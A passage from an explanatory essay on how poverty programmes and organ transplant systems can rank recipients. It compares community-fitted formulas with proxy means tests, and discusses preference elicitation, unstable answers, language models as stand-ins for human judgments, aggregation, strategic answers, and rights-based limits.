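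Follett and Henderson tried the method on two sets of existing data. In Burkina Faso, 58 communities had chosen the poorest 20% of their households for a half-price health insurance scheme in 2009. Each community elected three informants, who each ranked all the households independently. The researchers had data on the traits, consumption and ranks of 608 of these households. The Indonesian data came from the experiment with the 3-dollar payments and included 3,375 households in neighbourhoods that had held ranking meetings. In both countries, the researchers fitted the formula to half the households and tested it on the rest.

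The formula selected the same number of households as the villagers had, so its exclusion error rate equals its inclusion error rate when the latter is measured as a share of recipients. The table gives error rates for the smallest and largest samples used to fit each formula.

| | Burkina Faso | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Community-calibrated formula, judged against villagers' rankings | 53% to 41% | 36% to 26% |
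| Proxy means test, judged against consumption | 65% to 57% | 40% to 30% |
| Lottery | 80% | 70% |

An ordinary proxy means test also predicted the villagers' rankings, but less well than the new formula at every sample size.

Follett and Henderson conclude that their formula outperforms the proxy means test "on its own terms", but they measure the formula's errors against villagers' rankings and the test's errors against consumption. The comparison shows that visible traits predict the rankings better than they predict consumption, which is unsurprising if villagers themselves judge by roofs and livestock. Whether the new formula would find more of the households that consume least remains untested by this comparison.

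### Are the weights preferences or guesses?

The two kinds of formula weighted some traits very differently. In Burkina Faso, having a member with higher education counted about five times as much as the average trait in the villagers' rankings, but hardly at all in the proxy means test. Owning a bullock counted one and a half times as much as the average trait for villagers, but had a slightly negative weight in the proxy means test. In both countries, villagers treated a good roof as a sign of wealth, while the proxy means test gave it a negative weight.

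Follett and Henderson see these differences as evidence that the proxy means test conflicts with local preferences, but some of them may be due to sampling error. Each weight describes a trait with all the others held equal, and people with good roofs tend to be better off in other ways too. When traits overlap this much, a small sample can easily produce a weight with the wrong sign.

The larger problem is that Follett and Henderson read the villagers' answers about who is poor as preferences about who should get help. The weight on bullocks could mean that villagers think a family with a bullock has a weaker claim to help, or only that they treat the bullock as a sign of how well the family lives. The ratio of two weights is a value judgement only in the first case.

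Some evidence suggests that villagers' guesses contain useful information. Follett and Henderson cite a study from Burkina Faso in which a proxy means test was at first better than communities at identifying households with low consumption, but worse after one year. The communities had given more weight to traits that predicted future poverty. A ministry that cares about next year's poverty could therefore prefer the villagers' weights even if it shared none of their values.

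With this method, most villages would not have to rank their households. Ranking took half a day per community in Burkina Faso and can embarrass people whose poverty is discussed in public. In Indonesia, accuracy stopped improving once around 100 communities, or 900 households, had been ranked. A later update could need as few as 15 communities, because it would start from the old weights. The programme would still have to record the traits of every household.

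Follett and Henderson tested only prediction, not whether people would accept the result. A village that held no meeting would receive a list from a formula whose weights came from strangers' rankings. That might satisfy people who only want a list that matches their own views, but probably not those who want local people to choose.

### Asking about goals instead of cases

Rankings of households don't show what people want a programme to achieve. Research on organ transplants, which also have to be rationed among people who all need them, has gone further on this point. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking people to choose between two patients confuses means with ends. Someone who puts the sicker patient first can't see how that choice, repeated thousands of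 times, would change the number of people who die while waiting. The researchers would rather ask people about the ends and let a computer find the rule that best achieves them.

The same group tested this approach in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026). They showed respondents pairs of possible results for the whole American heart transplant system. In one pair, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged areas.

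The model scores each option as a weighted average of six outcomes, each scaled from 0 to 1. Every answer rules out some possible weights. If a respondent prefers the first option in the example, she can't care only about survival. The computer chooses the next pair so that either answer will rule out a large share of the remaining weights. If 30 questions of this kind don't determine the weights, it switches to a slower procedure that is certain to finish.

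The 26 respondents, all from academic communities, needed about 40 questions on average. The researchers then gave each of them ten more pairs, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers, or 80% excluding pairs that respondents called too close to decide. The researchers averaged the weights, trained an allocation rule to follow the averages, and simulated it on real patients and donors from April to December 2019.

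| Outcome | Average weight | Current US rule | Rule that maximises life years | Rule fitted to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| Patients without a transplant who survive a year | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Hard-to-match patients who get a heart | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
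| Patients from disadvantaged areas who get a heart | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles a heart travels | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score, as share of the best possible | – | 66% | 95% × 0.97 = 92% | 95% |

The best possible score is that of a planner who knew in advance which patients and hearts would arrive. A rule that only maximises predicted years of life, using no survey of people's values, reaches 92% of that score and 97% of the fitted rule's score. Most of the improvement over the current rule therefore comes from the extra years of life. Using the survey mainly increases the share of patients from disadvantaged areas who get a heart.

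The study drew on 26 academics and did not sample people on the waiting list, so it shows that the method works but not what Americans want. A ministry could use the same method to allocate cash. In the earlier example of a village with 30 poor households, it could ask residents whether they would prefer that 15 of those households get nothing and the total shortfall is $1,500, or that nine get nothing and the total shortfall is $1,740.

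To offer such choices, the ministry has to forecast what each rule would do. Its forecasts of who gets paid will be more reliable than its forecasts of who gains most. People asked only about goals may also miss consequences they would object to in a particular case. A resident might approve of a rule because it cuts the total shortfall, then discover that it excludes a sick widow because her house has a good floor. Asking about cases as well can help people notice such consequences and reconsider.

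### Answers that change

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six pairs came up twice in every session, in a different layout each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average. They changed more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

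Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any fitted rule can be. If a woman departs from her usual answer 15% of the time, even a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right only 85% of the time. Models fitted to individual respondents were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the group with the least stable answers than for the group with the most stable ones.

Some participants relied on fewer traits as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or practice may have helped them work out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that a record of choices can't show which explanation is right, although tiredness would be a reason to trust the early answers and learning would be a reason to trust the later ones. They recommend also asking people for their reasons.

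The study did not test considered preferences directly, because participants received no new facts and had no discussion between sessions. A programme could provide both and then ask again a few weeks later. Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a big sample, so they are a smaller problem for a national formula than for a model of one person. A change that affects everyone at once, such as after a drought, would not cancel out.

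### Language models as stand-ins

Questioning people repeatedly is slow, so a ministry might instead ask a language model what people would want. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on kidney cases that people had judged in earlier studies. The models' choices matched people's when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often differed when each patient had something in their favour. In one comparison, the 289 respondents generally gave more weight to a patient's age than to drinking habits, while many of the models did the reverse.

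The models' answers also showed much less disagreement than people's. Across 14 cases, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers. When the researchers offered a coin flip as a third option, people chose it far more often than the models did.

The researchers took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller language models on 30 of each person's choices, and tested them on the other ten. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%. But a decision tree, a short list of yes-or-no questions that anyone can read, reached 78% with the same data, so a ministry that has already collected people's answers may have little use for a language model. The trained models also flipped coins more often, but mostly in cases where the person had made a definite choice.

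A later study, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found the opposite problem in tests of 12 newer and older models in 19 configurations, with and without extended reasoning. In each case, one of two kidney patients had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or drug use. People and models gave almost the same average rating for how responsible such patients were for their behaviour (4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale). But 67.6% of people then gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9.4% of choices by models with extended reasoning and 24.7% by models without it. The models mostly chose at random, and on average they rated a decision based on past behaviour as more unfair than people did.

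Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the cases. Here the two patients differed in only one trait, and the models did not base their choice on it. The models still chose randomly when the researchers reworded the option as a coin flip. So a ministry can't correct for the difference only by making a model more or less decisive.

The models' answers are poor evidence of what people think, though they are not necessarily wrong, since there is no consensus that patients should lose priority for having harmed their own health. Both studies are about medicine, and a model might match people's views better or worse on cash for poor households.

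### Adding up different views

Even if everyone's answers are honest and stable, a programme has to turn them into one rule. Suppose a village has one payment to give. Half the villagers want to help the household least able to work, and the other half want to help the one with the most small children.

| Household | Days of work it can do a week | Small children | First group's rank | Second group's rank | Average rank |
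|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Labourer | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Carpenter | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Young family | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The average puts the labourer first, although neither group does. If the carpenter moves away, the other three households tie with an average rank of 2 each, so the labourer's lead depended on a household that was never going to be paid.

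The labourer may be a reasonable compromise if both groups accept him as one. With two payments, the village could instead let each group choose one recipient, and the money would go to the widow and the young family. It could also draw lots between the two rules. These are different ways to be fair to people who disagree, and the rankings alone don't show which is best.

Averages can also hide how strongly people disagree. In the heart study, the weight on hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 but a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few respondents must have cared about these patients a great deal and most hardly at all. Follett and Henderson's method has a related weakness when it combines several people's rankings, because it can give more influence to those who fit the common pattern. When the researchers shuffled one informant's rankings at random, the model correctly treated them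 as unreliable. But an informant with unusual values would also fit the pattern badly, and her rankings could be wrongly treated as unreliable too.

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, warns that a single model fitted to many cultures could produce a rule that none of them holds. AllotNet, a model for allocating humanitarian aid, instead keeps eight sets of weights and mixes them according to facts about the respondent. As of November 2026, it had been trained only on 104 million answers from synthetic respondents, whose values Nowak had fixed in advance. The model recovered those values well, which shows that the software works, but the test did not measure what real people want.

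### Strategic answers

People who know that their answers will shape a rule have a reason to exaggerate. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of heart transplants. Small rural centres gain when hearts can travel farther and urban centres lose, so staff at each have an incentive to overstate or understate how much distance matters. Patients' families can also exaggerate the importance of whatever trait would move their relative up the list. The researchers cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that any voting rule for three or more options will sometimes reward a dishonest vote, unless one person decides everything or some options can never win.

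Taking the median of people's answers partly protects against exaggeration. Suppose five residents think a widow's gain should count 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 times as much as anyone else's. Both the mean and the median are 1.2. If the last resident claims to want 3.0, the mean rises to 1.52, but the median stays at 1.2. This protection works for a single number but not for a whole ranking, and a minority's views may have no effect on the median.

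Questions about goals may be harder to exploit than questions about traits. A widow can easily guess that a higher weight on widowhood would help her, but not whether aiming for a lower squared poverty gap would. Organised groups can still work out which goals favour them. Anagnostides and colleagues expect transplant centres to argue for measuring survival after one year or after five, depending on which makes them look better.

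### Whose views count

The choice of respondents can determine the result. Suppose 90% of people in a district think a landless household's gain should count the same as anyone else's, and the other 10%, who are mostly landless, think it should count double. The mean weight is 1.1 and the median is 1.0. If the ministry counts the two groups equally, the mean rises to 1.5.

Different people have a claim to answer different questions. Neighbours may know who is poor, but a taxpayer in the capital does not. Taxpayers and foreign donors have a better claim to a say in what the programme is for, since they pay for it, but not to rank families they have never met. Recipients know what the money does for them but have an interest in keeping the rule that chose them, while non-recipients have an interest in changing it and are harmed by its mistakes. In Niger, a survey of recipients alone would have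 missed most of the differences in opinion between methods.

Outsiders' lack of a personal stake can be an advantage, so a ministry could ask people in one region about the rule for another. But these outsiders would know less about local life and could share the local majority's prejudices.

### Following preferences

Any proposal for using people's views has to deal with two problems. Villagers may regularly rank a herding minority as less needy than it is, and old women in the same villages may ask for very little because they have never had more.

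Some argue that a programme should follow the aggregated preferences of the people affected, because they have to live with the rule and officials have no special insight into what matters in a village. Follett and Henderson defend their formula partly on these grounds, as a way to respect local definitions of poverty.

A formula fitted to prejudiced rankings will apply the prejudice in every village in the programme, even if ethnicity is removed from the data. Suppose villagers add one point of apparent wealth for each goat and two points for belonging to the minority. Majority families own one goat on average and minority families own three, so their average scores are 1 and 5. If the formula is fitted using only the number of goats, the four-point gap will be attributed to the two extra goats, and each goat will get a weight of 2 instead of 1. Minority families will still lose out, even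 though the formula doesn't include ethnicity.

Follett and Henderson's method for correcting elite capture is a better remedy. They include a household's connections to local leaders when they estimate the weights, then set the weight on connections to zero when they calculate scores. In the example, if goat ownership also varies within each group, the model can find the true weights of 1 and 2, and the programme can set the weight of 2 to zero. This works only if the researchers have recorded the trait and allowed for the ways it affects rankings.

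Somebody also has to decide which weights to drop. Villagers' extra priority for widows and their lower priority for herders both appear in the formula as weights, and the rankings can't show whether either reflects compassion or prejudice.

Using considered preferences would help if the prejudice rested on a false belief, for example that herders have hidden savings, because villagers who saw the survey results might change their minds. But others might know the facts and still want the herders to come last.

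Philosophers use the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have lowered to fit what they can get. A rule that relies on what people ask for, or on how poor they feel, will give less to those who have learned to expect little. Neighbours' views may correct for this. Lowered expectations could explain why Indonesian widows rated themselves better off than their neighbours rated them, though the neighbours may have misjudged them.

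### Negotiated standards

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment, arguing that the standard theory of rational choice leaves open which preferences are morally acceptable. It proposes that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. The paper is about AI in general, but the idea suits a benefits office well, because its staff already have standards of this kind, such as applying the same rule to everyone, staying out of relatives' cases and giving reasons for refusals.

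Preferences would still matter as evidence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the proposal and adds that developers should justify the standards for each role through fair deliberation among stakeholders. A survey in a poverty programme could then inform the negotiations without deciding their outcome.

This approach guards against prejudice better than adding up preferences does, because a villager who wants herders to come last has to offer a reason that herders could accept. But the herders need to take part in the discussion. If everyone must agree, the herders can block a rule that harms them, but the majority can also block a better one, which leaves the old rule in place. If a majority vote is enough, the herders can no longer block a harmful rule on their own.

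Deprivation weakens people in negotiations too. A woman who has never expected help may not ask for it, and a family that can't wait until the next harvest may accept a bad standard now rather than wait for a good one next year. Deliberation can help if people learn through it what others receive, or if someone speaks up for them, but it can't guarantee that they will ask for as much as they need.

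### Limits set by rights

On a third position, preferences or negotiated standards count only within rights that no majority can remove. A right against discrimination would forbid giving herders a lower priority, and officials would have to check that the weight on goats didn't have the same effect. A right to subsistence would protect a destitute woman however little she asked for. This position handles both problems more reliably than the other two, because the protection doesn't depend on the villagers' goodwill or the woman's expectations.

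Rights still need interpretation. A strict ban on unequal treatment by sex could also forbid the extra priority for widows, unless widowers received it too. Villagers might object that widows face hardships that widowers don't, and a court would have to decide whether that justifies the difference. Rights also leave most of the ranking undecided. They don't determine how many cows should count as much as a motorbike, or whether to reach more households with smaller payments. A programme would still need people's preferences or a negotiated standard for those choices.

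The two rights also differ in cost. A ministry doesn't need a larger budget to stop marking down herders. But if a village has 40 destitute households and money for 30, the ministry can't fulfil a right to subsistence for all of them, however it ranks them. Changing the formula would only change which ten miss out, so their claim is against whoever sets the budget.
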